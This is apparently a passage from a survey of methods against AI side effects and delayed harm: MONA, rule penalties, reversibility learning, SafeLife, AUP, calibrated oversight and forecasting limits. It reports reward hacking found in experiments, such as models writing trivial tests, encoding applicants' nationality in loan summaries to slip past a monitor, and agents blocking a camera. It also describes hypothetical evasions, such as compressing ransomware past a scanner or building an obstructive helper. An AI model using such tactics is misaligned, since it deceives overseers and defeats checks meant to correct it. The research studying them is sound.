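MONA in effect sets the discount factor to 0, so distant gains don't count. That alone would make the agent far too short-sighted, so an overseer provides foresight by judging how useful each action looks for the rest of the task, without seeing what the action led to. The overseer may be a person, a team or another model.

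MONA is meant to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward through a bad strategy that needs at least two steps. In ordinary training, the reward for the second step also reinforces the first, even if nobody understands how the two are connected. With MONA, the first step earns only its own reward and whatever approval the overseer gives it.

Farquhar and colleagues tested this in three environments, using the same rewards for ordinary training and MONA. In the first, Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small Google model, wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. It earned reward for writing correct tests, but not for making them cover the whole problem. With ordinary training, the model learned to write tests that all had the same right answer, then code that passed them without solving the problem. With MONA, the model had a lower measured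 reward but did better on separate, high-quality tests, on average over ten runs of each method.

In the second environment, the model rewrote a loan application to remove the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it based on the rewritten text. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time.

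The model trained in the ordinary way learned to encode the applicant's nationality in its summaries. For a Welsh teacher it was supposed to accept, with an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113, the model wrote that the debt was very low relative to income. For an English teacher with identical finances, whom it was supposed to reject, it wrote of an "extremely low margin". The monitor's penalty stayed below 0.002 out of 1. When the researchers changed only the nationality, the ordinarily trained model's score fell sharply, while the score of the model trained with MONA stayed the same. The MONA model performed about as well as possible without information about nationality.

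The monitor may not have taught the first model to hide its reasoning. In one experiment, the researchers accidentally reversed the penalty, so the model earned reward for mentioning nationality, and it still used the code. They think this is because the model already tended not to mention nationality before training.

The third environment was a gridworld with two boxes, a hole and a camera. The agent earned 1 point for each box it pushed into the hole and lost 0.01 per step, and the episode ended when the camera detected a box going in. An agent that planned far enough ahead used one box to block the camera and then pushed both into the hole. An agent trained with MONA pushed in one box, as intended.

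Here the researchers also varied how many steps ahead the agent was trained to plan. Longer planning made the trick with the camera more likely. But when they added errors to the overseer's approval, the agent sometimes needed to plan further ahead to complete the task. Even with large errors, some planning lengths gave good performance without the trick.

### What short-sighted training gives up

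An agent trained with MONA can't learn a good strategy that nobody else understands. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of the 37th move that the Go program AlphaGo played in its second game against the champion Lee Sedol. Experts thought the move was a blunder, but it turned out to be brilliant. An overseer would probably not have approved it. Because of this limitation, and because people could still detect and correct most reward hacking, the researchers advised against using MONA on the systems of early 2025. They intended it for systems whose strategies people can no longer check.

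The overseer also has to judge actions without seeing their results. In another loan experiment, approval for a summary depended on the decision a fixed copy of the model made from it. The model again encoded nationality in its summaries, because a biased summary led the copy to the right answer and so earned more approval.

Farquhar and colleagues therefore disagree with Liang and colleagues, who delay the rating until a simulator has shown the outcome. Farquhar and colleagues accept that seeing the outcome can help against flattery, since a flattering answer earns its reward in a single step. But they warn that the same feedback can reward an early action for setting up a later deception, so they would rather keep outcomes out of the rating and use other methods against flattery. Showing raters the outcome worked well in the shop experiment, but the risk of rewarding a deceptive plan is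 greater when an agent acts many times before anybody checks the result.

MONA has no effect on harm that an agent can do in one step. In the programming task, for instance, the model could have copied the expected answers into its code. Designers therefore have to keep each step small enough for the overseer to judge. MONA also doesn't remove habits the model acquired before MONA training.

### Penalising steps that a program can check

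Another way to avoid setting a penalty for a distant harm is to penalise a recognisable step towards it. A designer may not know what will happen if an agent overwrites a file without reading it, but a program can easily check whether the agent read the file first. Li and Shi (2026) argue in *RLVP* that software is generally better at detecting bad moves than at judging progress. They keep the ordinary reward for finishing the task and add a penalty for each bad move.

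After every action, a fixed set of rules checks what the agent did and the state it was in. If the action breaks a rule, training lowers the probability of that action. If it meets a requirement, such as verifying a customer's identity, it earns a small reward. This avoids the credit assignment problem for any harm covered by a rule, because the penalty applies directly to the action that broke the rule.

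The penalty also helps when the outcome gives the agent nothing to learn from. A common way of training language models compares several attempts at the same task and reinforces those that score above the average. If four attempts all fail, each scores 0 and the model learns nothing. If one also deletes important files and loses a point, the scores are −1, 0, 0 and 0. That attempt is 0.75 below the average and the others are 0.25 above it, so the model can learn to avoid the deletion even though it still can't complete the task.

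Li and Shi first tried this on simulated system administration and customer service. Models trained only on the outcome learned to complete the tasks but broke a rule in nearly every episode. With the penalties and credits, nearly all episodes were free of violations, and task success remained high.

They then trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on TerminalBench, a benchmark in which agents type real commands into a computer. The rules penalised destructive commands, such as those that delete a directory or a database.

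| Measure | Outcome only | Outcome and penalties |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 12.2% | 9.7% |
| Violations per episode | 3.71 | 0.66 |
| Productive actions per episode | about 4 | about 13 |

Violations fell sharply, and not because the model did less. But it failed about nine in ten tasks under either kind of training, so, as Li and Shi acknowledge, the experiment can't show whether a capable agent would have to complete fewer tasks to obey the rules. An independent replication would be valuable, because Li works at Pine AI and a coding agent ran the experiments and wrote the paper under the researchers' direction.

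A penalty can also teach an agent to do nothing. When Li and Shi trained a larger model on mathematical proofs with a penalty for errors and no reward for finishing, its success rate fell to about zero in all three runs. They recommend penalising only specific bad actions and never a lack of progress, because an agent can avoid unproductive steps by taking no steps. This keeps the agent working, but it then receives no penalty for harmful inaction, such as ignoring a message about a gas leak.

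The method did worst on a simulated airline's customer service desk. General rules, such as confirming before making a change, led the agent to stop making changes. Rules taken from the airline's policies avoided this, but on average they did no better than training on the outcome alone. They specified which changes were allowed, but not which one the customer wanted. Li and Shi also tried having the model judge its own violations. It caught every violation that the fixed rules caught, but about 6% of the violations it reported were false, and training on its judgements left task success at zero.

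Someone has to write the rules, and Li and Shi wrote theirs by hand. OpenAI's training against data loss, discussed in a later section, also starts from destructive actions that people have identified.

### Learning which steps nobody can undo

An agent can learn to recognise irreversible steps without being given a list of them. In *There Is No Turning Back*, Grinsztajn, Ferret and colleagues (2021) train a neural network to predict which of two observations from the same run came first. Ferret (2021), in *Self-Supervised Reversibility-Aware Reinforcement Learning*, explains the idea with a glass and a rubber ball. A glass that falls off a table is always whole before it is broken, so the order is obvious. A ball that falls bounces back up, so an observation of it on the floor is as likely to come before one of it in the air as after. If the network predicts the order with high confidence,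 the step between the two observations is probably irreversible.

They prove a result that supports this. Let p be the chance that the agent, acting as it does now, will return to the state it has just left. Let q be the chance that the earlier state comes second when somebody draws the two states at random from a run. Then

q ≥ p / 2

so a q close to 0 means that the agent is unlikely to return. It might still be able to return if it behaved differently. To cover that possibility, Grinsztajn and colleagues assume that the agent sometimes tries everything, with a probability of at least ρ for each action. If it is possible to undo an action in K steps, then

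q ≥ ρᴷ / 2.

This guarantee weakens quickly as K grows. With ρ at 0.1, q is at least 0.005 for an action that takes two steps to undo. For one that takes 17 steps, the lower bound is 5 × 10⁻¹⁸, which is far too small for a network to distinguish from zero. The network may therefore treat an action as irreversible when it is only slow to undo.

Reversibility-aware exploration uses the estimate to penalise actions that look irreversible, so the agent can still take one if the reward is high enough. Reversibility-aware control uses it to reject such actions, making the agent choose again until it picks one that looks reversible.

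Rejection worked well in simple environments. In one, the agent had to reach a goal by a stone path or over grass, which turned brown when stepped on. After learning from random movements, the agent with rejection never stepped on the grass in ten training runs, although it took longer to learn the task. In another, the agent had to balance a pole on a moving cart for up to 50,000 steps. An agent that moved at random, with the riskiest moves rejected, lasted all 50,000 steps, while two standard learning programs lasted at most 1,152 and 2,801.

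The penalty suited Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes onto targets and can't pull them back. Ferret estimates that about half the levels require at least one irreversible move, so banning such moves outright would make those levels impossible. With the penalty, the agent solved nearly all of 1,000 levels. Only about 1% of moves are irreversible, and the network identified them accurately, even though one box that looked stuck against a wall took 17 moves to free.

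The result depends heavily on the threshold for calling a step irreversible. The program misses irreversible steps if the threshold is too lenient, but the agent may be unable to learn its task if it is too strict. *Learning to Undo* (2025) criticises using a single threshold for every situation. It also objects that the network compares only observations within a fixed window of time, so it can miss a way back that takes longer. Its alternative keeps a running estimate of how often the agent gets back within a chosen number of steps.

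Neither version compares what happened with what would have happened anyway, so a penalty on every irreversible step could lead the agent to interfere, as in the sushi restaurant. A delayed harm can also begin with a step that is easy to undo. An agent that puts a vase on a conveyor belt can lift it off again, so the program may let the action through. If the agent has gone elsewhere by the time the vase reaches the end, it will be too late to act differently.

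### Does someone still have to foresee the harm?

A common objection to these methods is that they still depend on an overseer noticing a distant harm or a rule-writer thinking of it, even though the designer no longer has to set a penalty for it.

Farquhar and colleagues reply that MONA can work even when the overseer doesn't recognise the harm, as long as the overseer sees no benefit in the step that leads to it. They imagine an agent that learns to make money by emailing ransomware, with a scanner checking its outgoing code. Under ordinary training, the agent may discover that compressing the code gets it past the scanner, and the money that follows reinforces the compression. With MONA, compression earns extra approval only if the overseer can see why it would help with the task. An overseer who has never thought about scanners has no reason to prefer compressed code, so the agent doesn't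 learn to compress it.

Keeping distant outcomes out of the objective works well when the harm is part of a strategy for earning reward. Path-specific objectives have a similar advantage, since the designer has to know which part of the world is delicate but not what could go wrong with it. Learned reversibility requires even less knowledge from the designer, though the network must have been trained on similar steps.

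The reply is much weaker when harm follows from a step that looks useful in itself. For example, an overseer who has forgotten about the lighting tool will approve the graphics driver update. No rule forbids the update, and reinstalling the old driver would undo it, so neither a list of violations nor a reversibility test would stop the agent.

Farquhar and colleagues point out that overseers can take their time, because training doesn't have to keep pace with the agent. They suggest an overseer could consult a prediction market or commission a research team. A team with a day to examine the driver update might well find the dependency. But it couldn't spend a day on every step of a long training run, so in practice another model would have to learn from the team's judgements and predict them for the other steps. That model would have to detect dependencies the team had never examined.

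## Can harmful change be recognised without knowing what people value?

Supporters of impact measures think that a program can recognise most serious damage without knowing what people value. Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, gives the example of an AI that kicks a credit card under a fridge while crossing a room. Its designers never thought to penalise this, but in some objective sense the AI has messed up the room. Supporters of learning people's preferences reply that this is a mess only because of what people want, since a robot that wipes crumbs off a table also changes the room.

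### A test that hides the harm from the agent

The gridworlds in earlier sections are tiny, and each contains one side effect that its builders had in mind, so a method can do well by suiting that one case. *SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) therefore introduces a larger test in which side effects arise from the rules of the world. SafeLife is based on Conway's Game of Life, where every square of a grid is either alive or dead. At each step, a dead square with exactly three living neighbours comes to life, a living square with fewer than two or more than three dies, and every other square stays as it is. Some patterns stay still, some blink and others spread chaotically, so one careless change can destroy a pattern elsewhere on the grid several steps later.

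The agent walks around the grid, can create or destroy a living cell next to it, and finishes by leaving through an exit. It earns three points for each cell it adds to a blue square on creation levels, and one point for each red cell it clears on removal levels. Green patterns near or among the targets don't affect the reward, and many fall apart if the agent disturbs them. Some levels also contain spawners, which keep producing yellow cells at random.

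The side-effect score compares the green cells at the end of a run with those that would have been there if the agent had never acted. It measures how far cells would have to move to turn one arrangement into the other, so a cell that has shifted by one square counts for less than a cell that has disappeared. Wainwright and Eckersley want researchers to use this score only for testing. An agent could easily learn to leave green cells alone if training penalised it for touching them, but that wouldn't show whether it could avoid harms its designers hadn't thought of.

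Some agents trained with no penalty and others with a simple one, which subtracts λ from the reward for every cell that differs from its starting state. On creation levels without spawners, a λ of 1 reduced side effects from 0.35 to 0.21, on a scale where 1 is the most damage possible, and reduced task completion from 48% to 42%.

The simple penalty failed on boards that changed by themselves. On removal levels with spawners, a λ of 0.5 raised the disruption of yellow cells from 0.09, about what chance would produce, to 0.91, because the agent destroyed new cells to keep the board as it had started. On levels where the agent only had to find the exit, a λ of 0.1 cut the share of successful runs from 64% to 7% without reducing the disruption of green cells.

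### Preserving one random goal

In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) tested attainable utility preservation (AUP) on SafeLife. In the earlier gridworlds, researchers could give every state its own random reward, but SafeLife has billions of states, and learning the value of such a goal would take far too much data. Turner and colleagues instead had the agent first move at random for 100,000 steps while a neural network learned to compress each picture of the board into one number. They used that number as the single auxiliary reward, although nobody had chosen it for its meaning.

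Over the next million steps, a second network learned to estimate how much of this reward the agent could collect after each possible action. The agent then trained on its real task for 3.9 million steps, with a penalty for any action that changed this amount compared with doing nothing. λ rose gradually from 0.001 to 0.1 so that the agent could learn the task before the penalty became large.

The table compares AUP with an agent trained using the same learning algorithm but no penalty. The last column compares the simple penalty on changed cells with AUP.

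| Task | AUP's side effects, as a share of those with no penalty | AUP's reward, compared with no penalty | Simple penalty, compared with AUP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creation, fewer green cells | 28% | higher | similar side effects, less reward |
| Removal | about 75% | about the same | far fewer side effects, less reward |
| Creation, more green cells | 63% | lower | fewer side effects, less reward |
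| Creation with spawners | 39% | 11% higher | usually no reward at all |

On the first three tasks, nothing moved unless the agent disturbed it, so the number of changed cells tracked the hidden score well. AUP's advantage was clearest on the task with spawners, where the simple penalty made the agent wander erratically.

AUP also leaves the agent freer to move things that it can put back. Turner and colleagues prove that if an agent can get from one state to another, and back again, in at most k steps each way, then the value of any goal with rewards between 0 and 1 differs between the two states by at most

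(1 − γᵏ) / (1 − γ)

The discount factor γ was 0.97 in these experiments. If the agent needs three steps to put a crate back, moving it changes the value of the auxiliary goal by at most 2.9. An irreversible push can change that value by up to 33, but the simple penalty is the same in both cases.

The results have several weaknesses. Turner and colleagues mostly measured agents on the same eight levels they had trained on. In a separate experiment where every episode used a new level, one version of AUP still showed signs of reducing side effects without losing reward, but side effects generally increased with the number of levels. A random goal made without the compression network helped only slightly, except on the task with spawners, where it removed 48% of side effects. When λ rose well above 0.5, the agent stopped moving.

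It is also unclear why a single auxiliary goal was enough. Turner and colleagues again suggest that damage hinders many goals at once, but this doesn't explain why agents with four or eight did worse, even though extra goals had helped in the gridworlds.

SafeLife offers limited support for impact measures. AUP protected green patterns without any information that people wanted them. However, the side-effect score counts every disturbance of a green pattern as harm, so it favours any method that preserves what is already there. If people had wanted only half of those patterns, AUP could not have distinguished them from the rest.

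### A penalty that adjusts itself

To use AUP, a designer has to estimate how well the agent could pursue each auxiliary goal and choose λ in advance. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* removes both requirements. In its method, Calibrated Collective Oversight, any program that can score an action can act as an overseer, including another language model. At each step, the agent considers several actions, one of which is a safe default a₀, and gives each a usefulness score U. The system chooses the action with the highest value of

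U(a) − λ × sum over overseers of |score(a) − score(a₀)|

As in AUP, the penalty measures difference from the default in either direction, so it also applies to actions that the overseers think are much better than the default.

After each action, the system receives a loss ℓ between 0 and 1, which says how bad the result was, and updates λ:

new λ = old λ + η × (ℓ − α)

α is the average loss the user is willing to accept, and η sets the size of the adjustments. If both are 0.1, a loss of 1 raises λ by 0.09, and a harmless step lowers it by 0.01.

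Adding up these adjustments gives the guarantee. After n steps, the average loss differs from α by exactly (final λ − starting λ) / (η × n). Let L be a level of λ at which the agent always chooses the default. The default is harmless by assumption, so once λ reaches L it starts to fall, and it can never be more than η above L. Therefore

average loss ≤ α + ((L − starting λ) / η + 1) / n

Suppose L is 1, λ starts at 0, and α and η are both 0.1. The limit on the average loss is then 0.21 after 100 steps and 0.111 after 1,000. It holds for any sequence of situations, even one an opponent chose.

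The researchers tested the method on two games from MACHIAVELLI, a collection of text adventures in which players can get ahead by lying, stealing or killing. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored the options for usefulness. Five overseers, all running the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, scored them for harm, honesty, respect for autonomy, fairness and loyalty. The default was the option with the fewest ethical violations, and the loss counted only violations the agent could have avoided.

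| Setting | *Hero of Kendrickstone*: violation rate | Reward | *Pendragon Rising*: violation rate | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the default | 0% | 35 | 0% | 250 |
| α = 0.05 | 6.2% | 40 | 6.1% | 316 |
| α = 0.10 | 10.9% | 49 | 8.2% | 332 |
| α = 0.15 | 12.7% | 56 | 12.0% | 343 |
| No oversight | 21.5% | 54 | 30.0% | 435 |

The violation rates were close to their targets after only 100 steps. At the loosest target, oversight did not reduce the agent's reward in the first game but reduced it by about a fifth in the second. Sonnet 4.5 also labelled the violations, so these rates are only as reliable as its labels. In a separate test, using weaker models' scores kept a coding agent's rate of deliberately flawed work close to the chosen target.

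Another experiment compared the method, which uses an adjustable penalty, with AUP at a fixed λ. An agent crossed a grid where animals were common in summer and scarce in winter, and any step onto an occupied square counted as a violation. When both methods had violation rates of about 23%, the agent earned a reward of 70 with the adjustable penalty and 62 with the fixed one. In a winter run of 70 steps, the agent with the fixed penalty stood still for 33 steps in a row. The agent with the adjustable penalty explored more but also did more harm, with a total of 55 compared with 19 for the fixed penalty.

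The guarantee limits only the average loss over a long period, so it does not rule out a single catastrophe. The paper recommends separate monitoring for very rare disasters. Because λ falls after every harmless step, the system also becomes steadily more permissive until it causes harm. That may be tolerable when the harm is a lie told to a character in a game, but it would not be if the harm were losing a hospital's records.

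The guarantee also depends on somebody noticing the harm. If losses are noticed at most D steps late, the limit rises by D / n. In the example above, a delay of 500 steps would raise the 1,000-step limit from 0.111 to 0.611. A harm that nobody ever notices is never counted in the loss. The overseers must also score a harmful action differently from the default. If every overseer gives the two the same score, the penalty is zero, and no value of λ will stop the agent from choosing the harmful one.

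### Value judgements inside the penalty

Lindner and colleagues argue that impact measures also depend on value judgements, which designers make when they choose the baseline, the deviation measure and λ.

The stepwise baseline fails for an agent driving a car, because the car would crash if the agent stopped acting. The inaction baseline probably includes a crash too if the agent takes over while the car is moving. The designer therefore has to decide what counts as safe driving.

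Lindner and colleagues illustrate the deviation measure with an AI that runs a chemical plant and loses λ points of reward for every kilogram of waste. Suppose two reactions make the same amount of product, worth 100 points, but one releases 10 kg of poison and the other 40 kg of oxygen. The first scores 100 − 10λ and the second 100 − 40λ, so the AI prefers the first to the second at every positive λ. If λ is above 10, both reactions score below zero and the AI shuts the plant down.

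AUP measures only the agent's own options, and a control program loses none when poison kills the fish in a river. So AUP can miss this harm even if, as a supporter could argue, weight is a poor measure of impact and poison matters because it takes away options. Lindner and colleagues accept that designers could choose auxiliary goals that reflect what people value, which for the plant might include a clean river. But the designers would again have to think of everything worth protecting.

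At the chemical plant, λ says how much product is worth a kilogram of waste, which chemistry alone can't settle.

A general penalty also discourages good side effects. If the plant's AI found a way to capture carbon dioxide at no cost, people would presumably want it to, but the capture would count as a deviation. Even an AI that could predict how its movements alter the weather would still need to know that people mind a hurricane but not slightly different weather.

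### When the task is to change a great deal

Some tasks are worth doing only because they change a great deal. In *Worrying about the Vase*, an online essay on impact measures, TurnTrout imagines an agent that cures cancer and then kills an equal number of people to keep its overall impact low. The stepwise baseline removes the reason for the killings, but it still penalises the cures. Patients who would have died live decades longer, cancer wards close and pension funds pay out more, which are all large departures from what would have happened without the cure.

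The designer could lower λ until curing people is worth the penalty, but the agent may then also accept a harmful change of similar size if it speeds up the cure. Armstrong and Levinstein's proposal to exempt the intended result works better, but the designer then has to decide which consequences of that result are also exempt. Someone who wanted a cure would presumably also want the longer lives that follow, though perhaps not every economic change that comes with them.

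TurnTrout proposes a compromise called whitelisting. The agent sees examples of acceptable changes and is penalised for any other change in what it believes an object to be, such as a vase turning into fragments. In 100 random gridworlds with moderate noise, an ordinary learner broke more than 80 vases, while an agent with a whitelist caused no side effects. If an acceptable change is missing from the list, the agent misses an opportunity but does no damage.

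This requires people to say which changes they accept, but not to list every harm. It still misses damage that leaves an object looking the same. For example, the agent could erase a hard drive with a powerful magnet without penalty, because the drive would still be a drive.

### Building a helper

A capable agent might also look for gaps in the penalty. AUP measures what the agent itself could achieve, so the agent might keep its own abilities unchanged and build a helper to do the task by any means available.

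Suppose two auxiliary goals are worth 10 and 6 to the agent if it waits. Building a helper that obeys the agent would raise both values, and AUP would penalise the increase. But the agent could design the helper to ignore orders and obstruct the agent just enough to keep the values at 10 and 6. AUP would not penalise building this helper. With the stepwise baseline, it would not penalise the helper's later actions either, because they would happen whether or not the agent did anything more.

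The best reply, from *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures*, is to write a penalty that doesn't refer to the agent. Armstrong and Levinstein's variables would suit this, because the air pressure in Dhaka counts in the same way whoever changes it. When the agent builds the helper, the program must still look far enough ahead to predict what the helper will do. A designer who uses such a penalty also gives up the measure of ability that worked in SafeLife, and has to choose variables that would reveal the harm. The SafeLife experiments don't settle the matter, because each level had only one agent.

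### Influence too small to trace

An agent can also avoid a penalty by causing effects that the program calculating the penalty can't detect or predict. TurnTrout identifies this problem in whitelisting. The agent's observations are noisy, so the program discounts small shifts in beliefs about an object. If an agent changed something slowly enough, such as by draining a lake a millimetre a day, every step would look like noise. It might also take a small action that leads to a large effect the program can't foresee.

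TurnTrout replies that an advanced agent would presumably have accurate beliefs, so the program wouldn't need to allow for noise. A similar reply applies to the small action with large consequences. The agent has to predict those consequences to use them deliberately, so a penalty based on the agent's own predictions would include them.

This reply is good for an agent that plans with an explicit model but weaker for one that learns by trial and error. Training can reinforce an action because of its distant results even if no part of the program predicts them. In the SafeLife experiments, the penalty came from a separate network, which Turner and colleagues stopped training before the agent began learning under the penalty. The agent could therefore, in principle, discover effects that this network did not capture. They acknowledge that the auxiliary values may not reflect an agent's effects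 on distant parts of the world.

### Restraining other people

A penalty that counts changes other people make gives the agent a reason to interfere, as in the sushi restaurant. TurnTrout calls such an agent "clingy". The SafeLife agents that destroyed new yellow cells were interfering with a random process in the same way. An agent working among people might lock objects away so that nobody could move or break them.

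TurnTrout uses a forest fire to show how hard it is to decide which effects an agent is responsible for, which complicates the obvious remedy of counting only those effects. An agent might light the fire itself, persuade somebody to light it, or unintentionally provoke somebody into lighting it. It might also set off a long chain of events that leads a person already inclined to start fires to start this one. The basic counterfactual test treats all these cases alike.

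The stepwise baseline takes people's reactions as given, so the agent has no reason to prevent them, but it can avoid a penalty by getting people to do harm for it. If it paid somebody to burn down the forest, then without rollouts it would not be penalised for the fire, just as it would not be penalised for breaking a vase by dropping it from a tall building.

With rollouts, the penalty for making the payment would include the fire. But it would also include everything else that people do as a result of the agent's work, so an agent that repairs a bridge would be penalised for the journeys people then make across it.

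The penalty wouldn't necessarily lead the agent to restrain people, because restraint is a large change too. If the agent locked people in a room, the rollout would show them staying inside when they would otherwise have gone about their day, and the penalty would be high. But the penalty wouldn't discourage an agent from controlling people by withholding help, because withholding help counts as doing nothing. It would also still penalise the bridge repair. To separate useful help from paying an arsonist, somebody has to say which kinds of influence on other people are acceptable.

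### How much the working versions already contain

AUP in SafeLife used less information about values than any other method that worked in experiments. Nobody told the agent that green cells mattered, and its auxiliary goal came from random exploration. But its success depended on a task reward that covered every change people wanted, a harmless way to do nothing, and surroundings worth preserving as they were.

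The experiments in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* used much more information about what people value. In the grid with animals, each auxiliary goal was to avoid harm to one of the eight species, so even the version with AUP's fixed λ included the information that those animals mattered. In the text adventures, the overseers had instructions about five ethical concerns, and the default and the loss both came from a list of 13 kinds of violation. The penalty formula came from AUP, but people supplied nearly all the information about which actions were bad. This is still easier than writing a complete reward, because people only need to describe the violations and choose an acceptable rate.

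Turner also treats the problem as incomplete information about values. In his formal version, a person tells the AI its true objective only after it has started to act. Until then, the AI tries to keep its expected performance high across a range of plausible objectives. One random goal was enough to reduce side effects in SafeLife, but at the chemical plant somebody would have to know to include a clean river among the plausible objectives.

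## How far ahead can consequences be predicted?

An agent that knew exactly what people value could still do great harm if it couldn't predict the effects of its actions. Schimpf and Fluri conclude this in *Open Problems in Negative Side Effect Minimization*. Their reason is that almost every system people care about is only partly observable. Any penalty on delayed harm needs a forecast, whether from an inaction rollout, a hindsight simulator or a causal model.

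Forecasts of an action's consequences fail for three reasons. Small errors add up over many steps, chaotic systems magnify errors too small to measure, and a model may have no variable for the thing that goes wrong. Better data reduces accumulated errors, but it helps much less against chaos and may not help at all if nobody recorded the missing variable.

### Errors that compound

Suppose a harm lies ten links away from an action, and a model predicts each link correctly 90% of the time. If the errors are independent, the chance that it predicts the whole chain correctly is

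0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35.

If errors are independent, a model that predicts each link in a causal chain correctly 99% of the time will get a whole chain of ten links right about 90% of the time, and a chain of 100 links right only 37% of the time. Real errors are rarely independent. After one wrong prediction, the model forecasts the next link from a situation that doesn't exist, which usually makes its later predictions worse. But some errors don't affect the final outcome. For example, a vase dropped from a tall building breaks however it tumbles on the way down.

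Reinforcement learning has a standard bound for this, which researchers call the simulation lemma. Suppose the model's probabilities for the next state are wrong by at most ε at every step, and each step's reward lies between 0 and 1. After t steps, the predicted probabilities are wrong by at most t × ε. Adding this up over a horizon of H steps gives

value error ≤ ε × H(H − 1) / 2

With ε at 0.01, the error is at most 0.45 over 10 steps, where the highest possible total reward is 10. Over 100 steps, the error can reach 49.5, where the highest possible total is 100. The possible error grows roughly with the square of the horizon, while the highest possible total grows in proportion to the horizon.

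For a discounted total with no end, the bound is εγ / (1 − γ)². With γ at 0.99 and the same ε, the bound is 99 out of a possible 100, so it guarantees almost nothing. Lowering γ to 0.9 reduces the bound to 0.9 out of 10, but a harm 100 steps away then has a weight of less than 0.00003. Discounting the future more heavily therefore makes the forecast more reliable but removes most of the penalty for late harms.

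These bounds describe the worst case, and a good model may do much better. But a designer who knows only the model's one-step accuracy cannot guarantee more than that.

### Chaotic systems

In a chaotic system, tiny differences at the start lead to very different results. Schimpf and Fluri give the example of the weather, where the smallest measurement errors affect the whole forecast within days. Even a model with perfect equations has this problem, because nobody can measure the starting state perfectly.

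Suppose a forecast's error doubles every two days. Instruments a thousand times as accurate would extend the forecast by only about 20 days, because ten doublings multiply an error by 1,024. But in the simulation lemma, the error in the predicted probabilities grows at most in proportion to the number of steps, so halving the per-step error ε doubles the number of steps for which the total error is guaranteed to stay below a given level.

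Schimpf and Fluri argue that this growing uncertainty makes it impossible to compute rollouts properly for relative reachability, AUP or the future-task method. They say the problem is worst for the future-task method, because it simulates the default policy from the start of the episode, while the stepwise methods simulate it only from the latest step. They ran no experiments to test this.

The argument is strongest against a rollout that compares one simulated future with another, because in a chaotic world almost any action would make the two differ greatly. Armstrong and Levinstein proposed comparing the probabilities of outcomes, which avoids this problem.

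Chaos rules out long-range forecasts of particular events, but it is sometimes still possible to predict whether an action will make such events more or less common. Warmer seas, for example, make strong hurricanes more common, although no forecaster can give the date of one next year.

### Variables missing from the model

A model can perfectly predict every variable it contains and still miss a harm that involves variables it omits. Saisubramanian and colleagues consider some incompleteness inevitable. Nobody can list every condition an action needs in order to work (the qualification problem) or every indirect effect it may have (the ramification problem). Designers also omit details to keep the computation manageable. Training in a simulator doesn't solve this, because the people who build simulators also leave things out.

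Self-driving cars in Boston provide an example of a harmless objective with an incomplete model. The cars were instructed to avoid obstacles, so they stopped when seagulls stood in the road and didn't move for traffic. Users agreed that a car shouldn't hit a seagull, but the cars' model didn't include the fact that edging forward would startle the birds away, so the cars could drive on. Engineers were able to add this information later because a stationary car is easy to notice.

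An agent may observe an effect without recognising it as harmful. A robot's camera may record a scratch on the wall, but the robot has no reason to avoid making another unless its model or reward marks scratches as bad.

Klassen, McIlraith and Muise, in *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models*, distinguish two faults in models learned from data. A model may be unable to represent an effect, or it may represent the effect but wrongly treat it as impossible. In their example, a truck leaks oil on its way to a factory, and the oil blocks the path of a beaver and a raccoon. If the model records which squares have oil, a planner can find a route on which the truck cleans up a few squares. If the model has no variable for oil, nobody can tell the planner directly to avoid leaving any. If it has the variable but predicts that trucks never leak, the planner will accept an instruction to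 leave no oil and then choose a route that leaves some.

Learned models could also help, because a general-purpose model may contain many variables that the person setting the goal never considered. Klassen and colleagues therefore want researchers to train models on more effects than a particular goal requires.

### What happens to everything the objective omits

Even an agent with a perfect model can do unlimited damage if its objective leaves something out. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove this under the following assumptions:

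- People value L attributes of the world, and more of any attribute is better.
- The agent's objective mentions only some of these attributes, and it also increases with each one it mentions.
- Resources are limited, so the agent cannot keep raising some attributes without eventually lowering others.
- The agent keeps improving its objective as far as the resources allow.

If the agent settles into a final state, every attribute omitted from its reward is at its lowest possible level. Otherwise, the agent could lower one further and use the resources this frees to raise an attribute that the reward includes.

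The lowest level might be tolerable, so the main theorem adds a condition. The possible states that people rate at utility u or better must form a bounded set, for any u. Roughly, this means that if the agent pushes the world far enough in any direction, the result is either impossible or worse than u. Under this condition, every incomplete objective of this kind eventually leads to utility of u or below for people, however low u is, provided at least one omitted attribute can fall far enough. Without the condition, the result fails for at least one incomplete objective.

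Diminishing returns are a common reason the condition holds. Each further unit of a mentioned attribute is worth less relative to the resources it uses, while the omitted attribute matters at least as much when it becomes scarcer. The trade may be worthwhile at first, but the agent has no reason to stop when it becomes a bad one.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a recommender system. Its designers care about the sum of advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and the squares of the four can add up to at most 100. The system's objective includes only revenue and engagement. Suppose revenue and engagement each start at 1, the other two each start at 7, and none of the four can fall below zero.

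| Stage | Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | System's objective | True total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Halfway | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The objective improves throughout, but the true total rises and then falls below its starting value. In this example, the total stops falling when diversity and well-being reach zero. If they could fall without limit, and the other conditions held, the total could too.

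*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) lists this result among work on limiting how strongly a system optimises. Stopping the recommender halfway would give the best outcome, but choosing that moment requires knowing the true total, and the designers left out diversity and well-being because they are hard to measure.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that two remedies work, each under its own conditions. One is to make the agent keep every attribute that the objective omits at its starting level. If the objective then scores the included attributes as people would, any gain in the objective is an equal gain for people. This supports impact measures in theory, although a general penalty on change only approximates this remedy. To apply it exactly, the agent would have to leave unchanged a large set of attributes that nobody has listed.

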